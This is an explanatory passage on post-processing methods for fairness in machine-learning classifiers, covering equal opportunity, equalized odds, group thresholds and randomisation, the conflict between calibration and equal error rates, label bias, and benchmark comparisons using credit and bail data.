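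For the example population, where the classifier accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8, the most accurate solution rejects 26% of the people the classifier accepted in group A and accepts 15% of those it rejected in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 57.3% and a false positive rate of 28.8%, and accuracy is 64.7%. Because the rule doesn't use scores, a person in group A who scored 0.8 is as likely to be rejected as one who scored 0.6.

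The rule can do better if it has access to the scores. Lowering a group's threshold raises both its true and false positive rates, and plotting one rate against the other gives that group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

| Lowest score accepted | Group A: false positive rate | Group A: true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate | Group B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
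| 0.8 | 13.0% | 44.4% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 39.1% | 77.8% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 65.2% | 92.6% | 46.7% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, so their points on the graph must be at the same height. If scores vary continuously, a pair of ordinary thresholds can always achieve this. A simple search over the possible heights finds the pair with the lowest expected loss.

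Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. One threshold per group can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, where everyone or no one qualifies, or at a point with a poor balance of errors.

Making some decisions at random widens the choice of results. If a rule accepts everyone in group A who scores 0.8 and a random half of those who score 0.6, the group's results fall midway between the first two rows of the table. Mixing thresholds this way can produce any point between a group's curve and the diagonal line that represents pure guessing. Any point in this region for both groups satisfies equalized odds, and the best one is always on the upper edge of the shared region, which follows whichever group's curve is lower.

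The most accurate such point in the example is one where the two curves cross, at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 53.3%. To reach it, group A accepts everyone who scores 0.8 and 80 of the 300 people who score 0.6, chosen by lottery. Group B accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8 and a ninth of those who score 0.4. The lottery is needed because hundreds of people share each score. With finer scores, two fixed thresholds could reach a crossing point. If one group's curve lies entirely above the other's, however, the group with the better predictions has to operate at a point below its own curve, which no single threshold can reach.

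The next table shows the most accurate rule of each kind for the example population, along with the reject option.

| Rule | Selection rates, A and B | True positive rates, A and B | False positive rates, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 60%, 30% | 77.8%, 50% | 39.1%, 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Reject option, θ = 0.65 | 30%, 60% | 44.4%, 80% | 13.0%, 46.7% | 64.0% |
| Demographic parity at 30% | 30%, 30% | 44.4%, 50% | 13.0%, 16.7% | 67.0% |
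| Demographic parity at 60% | 60%, 60% | 77.8%, 80% | 39.1%, 46.7% | 67.0% |
| Equal opportunity | 35%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 17.4%, 16.7% | 67.5% |
| Equalized odds | 38%, 33.3% | 53.3%, 53.3% | 20%, 20% | 67.5% |

Helping one group and holding back the other can give almost the same accuracy. Under demographic parity, any selection rate from 30% to 60% gives the same 67.0% accuracy if it applies to both groups. The most accurate form of equal opportunity leaves group B's decisions unchanged and turns away 250 people in group A, 150 of whom would have repaid. Raising group B's true positive rate to group A's original 77.8% would also satisfy the criterion, with accuracy only 0.3 percentage points lower, at 67.2%. Maximising accuracy alone therefore leads to the version that helps nobody. A lender who would rather extend more loans has to reflect that preference in the costs assigned to the two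 errors.

### How close the adjusted rule comes to the best one

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a finished score can work as well as building a classifier for fairness from the start, provided that the score is the true probability of a positive outcome given all the features and the group. The features then add no information about the outcome beyond the score, so any rule that uses them can be replaced by one that has the same error rates and uses only the score and the group.

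Real scores only approximate the true probability, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the damage from a bad approximation:

loss of the adjusted rule ≤ loss of the best equalized-odds rule + 2√2 × d.

Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share who score above a given threshold may differ between the actual score and the ideal one. The distance d is the largest such difference across all groups, outcomes and thresholds. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the adjusted rule's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

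The theorem supports training for accuracy first and correcting for fairness afterwards, but a practitioner cannot calculate the bound, because nobody knows the ideal score. The theorem also does not guarantee that the best equalized-odds rule is accurate. With weak features, that rule may be little better than guessing. Hardt and colleagues advise getting better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

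### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people). They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 18% of people with that score defaulted. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender who breaks even at a default rate of 18%, which means that a bad loan costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as missing a good one.

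| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | in each group, the score at which 82% of people do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | one score for everybody, at which 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | the same share of non-defaulters qualifies in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in every group | 80.2% |
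| Demographic parity | the same share of people qualifies in every group | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule gave up almost no profit, as expected if the scores are close to calibrated within groups, since a single threshold is then the most profitable choice. But under that rule, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people who would not default. Under demographic parity, they had an easier time qualifying. Equal opportunity removed the difference and gave up less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity did.

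In the example population, equalized odds lowers accuracy barely more than equal opportunity does. Here it cost almost three times as much profit, because the scores predicted default less well for the minority groups than for white people. Equal opportunity still lets the lender use its better information about white applicants to screen out defaulters, while equalized odds requires it to classify everyone as poorly as the group with the worst predictions.

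The percentages are more useful for illustrating the criteria than for predicting a lender's accounts. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account because its higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. By comparison, the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%.

They also saw an advantage in making the lender bear the cost of its poor predictions, as equal opportunity does, because the lender can improve them and the applicants can't. Under a race-blind or profit-maximising rule, a small group whose members are hard to assess gets fewer loans, and the lender has little reason to improve its predictions for them. Equalized odds gives the lender an even stronger incentive than equal opportunity, because the cost of predicting a group badly does not shrink with the group's size. A lender can also respond by lending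 less. In the same data, equalized odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

### What error rates cannot reveal

Hardt and colleagues used two imaginary worlds to illustrate a limit of their own criteria. In the first, a feature such as the languages spoken at home reveals a person's group, and a driving record reflects how risky the person is. The most accurate score adds the two together, which looks like profiling, while the score that satisfies equalized odds uses only the driving record. In the second, repayment depends on wealth alone, and wealth differs between the groups. The most accurate score is wealth, while the score that satisfies equalized odds raises or lowers people's scores according to their group.

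Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two worlds, even though many people would call the correction in the first world the removal of discrimination and the one in the second a form of affirmative action. No test that uses only those quantities can distinguish the two worlds, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. They conclude that such a test cannot prove a system fair or unfair. A failure is a reason to look into how the features and outcomes arise.

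### The objection to random decisions

A lottery gives different answers to people with the same score. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, worked through a case based on the same 2003 credit data, with the scores on a lower scale. A white applicant with a score of 25 and one with a score of 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had, and no Black applicant had a 50% chance.

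Part of this complaint applies to every threshold. An ordinary cut-off also separates two people whose scores differ only slightly, and it always does so. In the example population, the score cannot distinguish the 300 people in group A who score 0.6, and equalized odds allows 80 of them to be accepted. A draw at least gives each of them the same chance. But the lottery also ignores differences that the score does capture, such as the one between the applicants with 25 and 49.5, and this problem is specific to the method.

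Small and colleagues keep the lottery but fix that fault by replacing the single fixed probability with a smooth curve, so that a higher score never lowers a person's chance and a small difference in score never changes it much. In tests on the credit data and on predictions of reoffending, the curves treated similar people more alike while preserving equalized odds and accuracy. The decision is still random for anyone between the two thresholds, and the curves still differ by group.

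Equal opportunity avoids most of the problem because it needs no lottery when scores are finely graded. The reject option also avoids it, by choosing which decisions to reverse based on how uncertain the classifier is. In *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) instead proposed finding people in the disadvantaged group whose decision would change if the classifier were told they belonged to the other group, and giving them that changed decision.

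Lohia and colleagues compared their method with the reject option and with Hardt, Price and Srebro's method on six tasks, using income, credit and reoffending data with two protected characteristics each. Only their method consistently reduced both the gap between groups and the number of people whose decision depended on their group, while keeping accuracy close to the original. The reject option brought selection rates closer together than their method did in five of the six tasks, but both older methods sometimes made more individual decisions depend on group. Lohia and colleagues' method works only on classifiers that take the group as an input. An attribute-blind classifier makes the same decision whatever group is recorded for a person, so the method changes no decisions, however large the gap between the groups.

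## How much accuracy parity costs, 2012 to 2018

Reweighing, separate thresholds and lotteries all narrow a gap by changing some of the classifier's decisions. If the classifier is better than chance, these changes make more right decisions wrong than wrong decisions right, judged by the recorded outcomes. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers worked out how much accuracy must be lost and which rule loses the least. They also disputed whether recorded outcomes are a sound way to measure that loss.

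### Reversing decisions without using scores

Kamiran and Calders calculated the loss for a classifier that gives only yes-or-no decisions. Suppose its decisions are right with probability a, and someone reverses a few of them at random. Each reversal spoils a right decision with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability 1 − a, so on average it costs 2a − 1 correct decisions. Halving the gap takes half as many reversals as closing it, so the loss rises in a straight line:

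loss of accuracy = (2a − 1) × k × reduction in the gap.

The factor k depends on the sizes of the groups. If the total number of positive decisions may change, reversing decisions only in the smaller group loses the least accuracy, and k is that group's share of the population. If the total must stay the same, each new rejection in one group requires a new acceptance in the other, and k is twice the product of the two groups' shares.

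In the example population, a is 0.7 and k is 0.5, so closing the gap of 30 percentage points lowers accuracy by 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 6 percentage points. An exact count gives 6.2, because the formula treats all decisions as equally likely to be right, while rejections in group B are right slightly more often than other decisions. Separate thresholds lower accuracy by half as much, because reversing the decision on someone who scores 0.4 or 0.6 loses 0.2 correct decisions on average, compared with 0.4 for a person picked at random.

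Kamiran and Calders plotted the trade-off on the Census Income data for a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes. Rules that used scores performed considerably better in all three cases, but Kamiran and Calders gave no general formula for such rules.

In their pre-processing experiments, preferential sampling lowered the decision tree's accuracy on Census Income by 1.75 points. Their formula implies that randomly reversing decisions to narrow the gap by the same amount would have lowered accuracy by between 3.1 and 4.2 points, depending on whether the number of positive decisions could change.

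### Why one threshold gives the greatest benefit

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that without a parity constraint, the best rule applies one threshold to everybody. They studied bail, where a judge detains or releases a defendant awaiting trial. Detention prevents a violent crime if the defendant would otherwise have committed one. It also has a cost, c, measured as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one crime.

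If p is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, detaining them has an expected net benefit of p − c. Here c is the cost of a detention as a fraction of the value of preventing a violent crime, so c is 0.5 if preventing a crime is worth twice what a detention costs. A rule's net benefit is the sum of p − c over everyone it detains, so the best rule detains people whose p is above c and releases those whose p is below it.

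A defendant's group affects the sum only through p. If a rule has different thresholds for two groups, at least one threshold differs from c. The rule then either detains some people whose detention lowers the sum or releases some whose detention would have raised it. The same proof works for loans, with c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) in place of c.

The proof requires p to be accurate, c to be the same for everyone, and the value of each decision to be independent of the others. It also counts only immediate costs and benefits.

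### Bail decisions in Broward County

To measure how much parity worsens decisions in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the records for a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10. The researchers trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. The model ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did, and adding race did not improve it.

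For each parity criterion, they then found the thresholds that prevented the most crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The table compares these rules with a single threshold that also detains 30%. A false positive here is a detained defendant who would not have committed a violent crime.

| What the rule makes equal for Black and white defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
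|---|---|---|
| Detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under the single threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, the rates were 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

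Demographic parity would jail a group of lower-risk people equal to about 5% of all defendants and release the same number of higher-risk people. The estimated rise in crime assumes that the number of detainees stays fixed. A county could instead reach parity by detaining more people, or it could replace jail with supervision, which would make a mistaken "high risk" label less harmful.

### The best rule under a parity constraint

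A decision-maker who wants parity anyway can still look for the cheapest way to get it. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, which turns a constraint into a price. For loans, let s be an applicant's score, let d be 1 if the rule accepts them and 0 if it does not, and let λ be the price of the gap in selection rates. The aim is to maximise

average of d × (s − c) − λ × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B).

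Let q_A and q_B be the groups' shares of the population. Accepting someone from group A widens the gap, so it is worth s − c − λ/q_A. Accepting someone from group B narrows it, so it is worth s − c + λ/q_B. The best rule accepts everyone whose acceptance has a positive value, which gives each group its own threshold:

- c + λ/q_A for group A
- c − λ/q_B for group B.

Raising λ moves the thresholds apart until the gap closes. In the example population, c and both shares are 0.5, so a λ of 0.05 gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. At that λ, accepting people in group A who score 0.6 and people in group B who score 0.4 is no better or worse than rejecting them. This is why accuracy was the same at every selection rate shared by both groups from 30% to 60%.

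Equal opportunity changes the formula, because accepting someone affects the true positive rate only if they turn out positive, which has probability s. The price therefore rises with the score. If m_A and m_B are the shares of the whole population who are positive cases in each group, the thresholds are

- c / (1 − λ/m_A) for group A
- c / (1 + λ/m_B) for group B.

In the example, m_A is 0.27 and m_B is 0.2. A multiplier of 0.045 gives thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.41 for group B. Nobody in group B scores between 0.41 and 0.5, so lowering that group's threshold from 0.5 admits no one new. This is why the most accurate form of equal opportunity turned people away in group A and left group B's decisions unchanged.

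Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the general form of these rules, including for decision-makers who want to reduce a gap without closing it. They also covered attribute-blind rules, where the threshold depends, as with reweighing, on how likely someone with given features is to belong to each group. At a price of 0.05 in the example population, a person whose features imply an 80% probability of belonging to group A would face a threshold of 0.56, and someone whose features fit both groups equally well would face 0.5.

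They then studied how the smallest possible loss grows as the requirement becomes stricter. For gaps in selection rates, they proved that the curve is convex, so each further point of parity adds at least as much loss as the one before. The size of the loss depends on how much the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. If the features that predict repayment reveal little about ethnicity, even a strict requirement may cause no loss, but if the same features predict both, the loss is large. In one of their examples, a single feature fully determines the outcome, and the loss rises in a straight line, as it does for Kamiran and Calders's perfect classifier. When the outcome is less certain, the line becomes a curve, because some decisions can be changed with little loss.

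### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Equal accuracy in this sense is compatible with the disparity ProPublica reported.

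Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with one equation, which links a group's error rates to its precision, the share of positive decisions that are right:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

For group A in the example population, the false positive rate is 0.54/0.46 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.778, or 39.1%, which matches the earlier count. The equation implies that two groups with the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates.

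In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, which covers 6,150 defendants and all kinds of reoffending, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At these base rates, a tool with a precision of 65% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups would have a false positive rate of 34% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants. No adjustment to the tool could remove this difference without making precision or the true positive rate unequal.

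Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Suppose that positive cases have an average score of u in both groups, and negative cases have an average score of v. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate b, so

b = b × u + (1 − b) × v, which gives b / (1 − b) = v / (1 − u).

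The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where u is 1 and v is 0. In the example population, the scores are calibrated and the base rates differ, so the groups' average scores must differ for positive cases, negative cases or both. Positive cases average 0.63 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and negative cases average 0.43 in group A and 0.33 in group B.

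Despite these theorems, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with equalizing one kind of error rate, such as the false negative rate, but no more than one. A designer can also keep calibrated scores and equalize both error rates afterwards with separate thresholds and lotteries. The same decision can then imply a different chance of repayment in each group. Under the equalized-odds rule for the example population, 76% of the people accepted from group A would repay, compared with 64% of those accepted from group B.

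### When people respond to the rule

Both theorems treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, studied what happens when people choose their behaviour with the rule in mind, as they might when deciding whether to declare all their income to a tax authority. In their model, a favourable decision is worth r to a person, and complying raises the chance of getting one from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. A person therefore complies if the cost of doing so is at most

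r × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The base rate is now the share of people whose costs fall below this limit, so an institution can change it. Penn and Patty first equalize the error rates, as Hardt, Price and Srebro did. They then adjust r separately for each group until the same share of each group complies. Chouldechova's equation then implies that precision is equal too, because the base rates and error rates are equal.

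The drawback of this solution is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Suppose compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other, and that the two error rates differ by 50 percentage points. With a reward of 2, 84% of the first group complies. The other group needs a reward of 4 to reach the same rate. Penn and Patty prove that unequal rewards or penalties are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, as they are here. If neither group's costs are consistently higher, equal rewards and penalties can sometimes work.

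Their result does not contradict the earlier theorems, which make an exception for equal base rates. It is not useful where the behaviour has already happened or is not a choice, as with a criminal record or a medical diagnosis.

### The case for a single threshold

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that equal error rates are usually the wrong goal. They preferred to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. Parity criteria break that rule. To equalize error rates, a court may have to detain a low-risk member of one group and release a higher-risk member of another.

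They also argued that a gap in error rates is poor evidence of a double standard, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50% and calibrated scores. In the first, half of the people score 0.4 and half score 0.6. In the second, half score 0.2 and half score 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, but the false positive rate is 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, and the true positive rates are 60% and 80%. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An average over everyone above a threshold is a poor guide to where the threshold is. With an algorithm, an auditor can check the threshold directly.

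A single threshold can serve the interests of different communities at once. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so detaining a dangerous defendant mainly protects that defendant's own community, which also bears much of the harm of needless detention. Where this holds, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each group considered alone. In a 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues concluded that parity definitions typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that another available policy would do better on every aim.

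This position allows the use of group membership. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Applying one threshold to those scores would hold women to a stricter standard, and the remedy is to use sex when estimating risk.

Calibration is also not enough to make a single threshold fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagined an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average of 20%. These scores are calibrated, yet a common threshold of 30% detains the Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants. A lender or court can produce the same effect through carelessness if it collects less useful information about one group. The spread of scores in the infra-marginality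 argument may therefore reflect the quality of the data as well as real differences between people, and unequal error rates are one sign that an auditor should check the data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accepted that different thresholds may be justified when a decision burdens one group more than another, or when its effects reach beyond the individual. For example, a university might value a diverse student body, and a bank's lending might affect the distribution of wealth over decades. They would set thresholds to serve those aims directly, because equal error rates may not.

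### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The strongest reply to the single-threshold argument is that label bias distorts p, the probability of the outcome. If heavier policing leads a model to overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, any drop in measured accuracy under parity occurs partly because the predictions match police decisions less often.

Suppose we change the example population so that one in five people in group B who would repay is wrongly recorded as a defaulter, at random, perhaps because a lender recorded their payments carelessly. Each recorded score in group B is then 80% of the true probability of repayment. The true probabilities are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the group's true base rate is 50%. The records for group A are correct.

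| Rule | Accuracy on recorded outcomes | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Demographic parity, accepting 30% of each group | 67% | 67% |
| Demographic parity, accepting 60% of each group | 67% | 70% |

Measured against the recorded outcomes, both forms of parity lower accuracy by 3 points. Measured against the true outcomes, accepting 60% of each group does not lower accuracy, because the people it adds in group B have an even chance of repaying. If mislabelling were any more common among those people, this rule would be more accurate than the single threshold. Accepting 30% of each group still lowers accuracy by 3 points, because it turns away people in group A whose records were correct.

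The theorem about single thresholds still holds, but it applies to true probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 on group B's true probabilities is equivalent to a threshold of 0.4 on its recorded scores. Someone who knew the extent of the mislabelling could therefore defend separate thresholds on the recorded scores, because they amount to a single threshold on the true probabilities.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a parity constraint can make this correction when nobody knows how biased the records are. They assumed that the best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in both, with its errors falling at random. The records for group A are accurate, but in group B some positive or negative cases are missing, and some of the remaining positive cases are labeled negative. The learner uses only these records to find the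 classifier that fits them best while satisfying a parity criterion.

They proved that equal opportunity can lead a learner to the classifier that is best on the true outcomes. Because cases are missing or mislabelled at random, this classifier accepts the same share of the recorded positive cases as of the true ones, so it still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. An unconstrained learner might reject everyone in group B. Under equal opportunity it would have to reject everyone in group A too, which would produce many errors on group A's accurate records. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity leads to that classifier however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positive cases remain.

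The table gives their results for three corrections, each subject to conditions of this kind.

| Correction | Positive cases missing | Positive cases mislabelled | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | works | works | works |
| Equalized odds | works | fails | fails |
| Extra weight on group B's positive cases | works | works | fails |

Equalized odds fails on mislabelled data because even a perfect classifier accepts people in group B who are wrongly recorded as negative, and these count as false positives. The weights in the last row raise the ratio of positive to negative cases in group B to the ratio in group A, which differs from Kamiran and Calders's formula. They fail when two biases offset each other. If group B has 600 negative and 200 positive cases, and the data omit 400 of the negative ones and mislabel 100 of the positive ones, a quarter of the recorded cases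 are still positive, as in the accurate data. The weights then do nothing, although half of the people who would succeed are labelled negative. Kamiran and Calders's weights also depend only on recorded base rates and group sizes, so they cannot correct this problem either.

Blum and Stangl rejected demographic parity altogether. Their argument is sound when positive cases are missing from the data, because the best classifier then accepts a smaller share of the recorded members of group B. It is weaker when the only problem is mislabelling. Changing labels does not change who is in the data, so the best classifier still selects from each group at the same rate.

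Mohit Sharma (2023) later relaxed some of these assumptions in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*. The paper reported that equal opportunity can recover the best classifier for any distribution of data, as long as that classifier is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. The fairness requirement is strong because, if the best classifier truly has unequal true positive rates, as the single threshold does in the original example population, enforcing equal rates rules it out.

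### What each side has to assume

Supporters of a single threshold have to assume that the scores predict true outcomes accurately in every group, and that a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. People who defend equal opportunity as a way to improve accuracy have to assume that the best classifier would have equal true positive rates across groups, and that errors in the records are unrelated to the features. Someone who values parity for its own sake doesn't need any of these assumptions, and can accept that parity lowers accuracy and use separate thresholds to keep the loss small.

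The recorded data alone cannot show which assumptions are right. The original example population and the version with mislabelled repayments have identical records, yet parity at 60% lowers accuracy by 3 points in the first and not at all in the second. The evidence has to come from outside the records, and it may differ between outcomes. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial distribution of people arrested matched victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. For some other offences, Blum and Stangl point to evidence that groups offend at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates. A single threshold is therefore easier to defend for a model that predicts violent crime than for one that predicts any arrest.

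## Comparing the methods on equal terms, 2017 to 2026

After 2016, many papers claimed to improve on group-specific thresholds, but most of their comparisons were flawed. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) refers to hundreds of papers that made this claim. The claims had some theory behind them, and many researchers assumed that thresholds were too simple to be the best way to narrow a gap because they leave whatever the model has learned unchanged.

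### A case where thresholds fail

Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved that adjusting scores gives a rule close to the best possible one if the scores are near the true probabilities. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where that condition fails. In one version of their example, half of all borrowers repay, and a lender knows only each borrower's group and one other feature. Group matches the outcome for 90% of borrowers, so most people in one group repay and most in the other default. The other feature matches the outcome for 80% of borrowers in each group.

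The most accurate classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and it is right 90% of the time. Its decisions don't distinguish between people in the same group, so if the lender adjusts them to satisfy equalized odds, everyone must get the same chance of acceptance and accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would have satisfied equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

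Here the lender could avoid the problem by keeping the scores. A model that estimates the probability of repayment from both group and feature gives people in the group that usually repays a score of 0.97 if they have the favourable feature and 0.69 if they don't. In the other group, the scores are 0.31 and 0.03. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second then accept exactly the people with the favourable feature.

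In a second example by Woodworth and colleagues, this remedy fails. A model limited to one input uses group and drops the feature, so everyone in a group has the same score and no threshold can separate them. They concluded that designers generally have to account for parity during training. Their own procedure trained a classifier under an approximate parity constraint on half of the data, but still used the other half to adjust the decisions afterward.

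In-processing methods were meant to make such choices between features during training. One of the best known is the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues (2018). *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) describes it as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other sets the penalties for violating the parity criterion. The approach produces a set of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

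### Unstable benchmarks

Constructed examples cannot show how often thresholds fail on real data. For *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues built an early public benchmark to compare methods on the same data, prepared in the same way. They ran each algorithm on ten random training-test splits of five datasets. No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset.

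The results of a single algorithm also varied greatly from one train-test split to the next. On the Adult data, for example, one in-processing method seemed to balance accuracy and parity between women and men best, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much across splits that Friedler and colleagues doubted it was the best choice. They recommended that researchers report results for several splits. Their benchmark included neither reweighing nor separate group thresholds on a finished model. The closest method it included was Calders and Verwer's adjustment of naive Bayes.

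*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) traces much of this instability to the models themselves. Individual models trained for the same task had very different error rates for each group. When the researchers combined many models for the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates shrank to between 1.8% and 3%. A comparison that picks one model from a handful of training runs may therefore credit a fairness method with a result that was due to chance. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) also criticises comparisons for relying on a few datasets that researchers often chose for convenience or popularity.

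### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt identified two further errors that had made threshold adjustment look worse than it was. One was comparing methods that left different gaps in error rates between groups. Software usually set thresholds for exact equalized odds, while rival methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy.

In the example population with groups A and B, exact equalized odds gives an accuracy of 67.5%. If the error rates may differ by up to ten percentage points, the best group-specific rule reaches 68.4%. It restores group B's original decisions and accepts 140 of the 300 people in group A who score 0.6, up from 80. Another method with a ten-point gap and 68% accuracy would look better than the exact rule, but thresholds with the same gap would be more accurate.

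A linear program finds the rule with the lowest expected loss for a given tolerance r. Each group's pair of error rates must lie within the region its ROC curve allows, and no two groups may differ by more than r in either rate. When r is zero, all groups must have the same pair of error rates, which often requires randomising some decisions. A small tolerance can remove the need to randomise.

The other error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A new method that uses a better learning algorithm than the one behind the thresholds may win for that reason alone. Cruz and Hardt's remedy, unprocessing, takes a model trained for fairness and sets group-specific thresholds to maximise its accuracy, with no parity constraint. The result shows how accurate the model's scores are once the fairness adjustment is undone. A researcher can then set thresholds for parity on the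 same scores and compare the two ways of reaching it.

In the example population, reweighing an ideal classifier changes a score of 0.5 to 0.43 in group A and 0.57 in group B. Unprocessing recovers the original decisions by using those two numbers as thresholds.

In the main experiment, Cruz and Hardt predicted five outcomes from US census survey records of people in the four largest racial groups in the data. They combined four ordinary learners with five fairness methods, which gave 20 combinations including the learners on their own, and trained each with 50 different settings. For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, chose the most accurate one on separate validation data, and set thresholds on its scores for a range of tolerances. They repeated this with only Black and white people, and once more on medical survey data. In total, they trained 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six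 datasets.

In every task, thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. Solving the linear program to set the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while the main version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Hardt had co-invented the threshold method, but the two researchers published their code and the results for each model, so others can check the comparison.

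The most accurate model was always a form of gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model was trained with a fairness method.

| Task, with four racial groups | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | ordinary gradient boosting |
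| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | ordinary gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | gradient boosting after removing correlations between features and race |
| Employment | 2.3 million | gradient boosting after removing correlations between features and race |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | gradient boosting with a version of the reductions approach |

Cruz and Hardt infer that in these cases the fairness method helped by producing more accurate scores. Chance may also have played a part, since each task had 300 models based on gradient boosting and many may have been almost equally accurate. Either way, the results support adjusting thresholds as the last step more strongly than they support ignoring fairness methods during training. A designer who follows Cruz and Hardt's procedure would include models trained with fairness methods among the candidates.

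The study did not test reweighing. Its two pre-processing methods were the correlation remover in the table and a method that re-encodes people's features to conceal their group. There is a theoretical reason to expect the same result for reweighing. If an ideal learner knows each person's group, reweighing changes the scores but not their order within each group, so thresholds on the ordinary scores can reproduce any decisions the reweighed classifier makes. This may not hold for real learners, especially those too simple to fit the data well.

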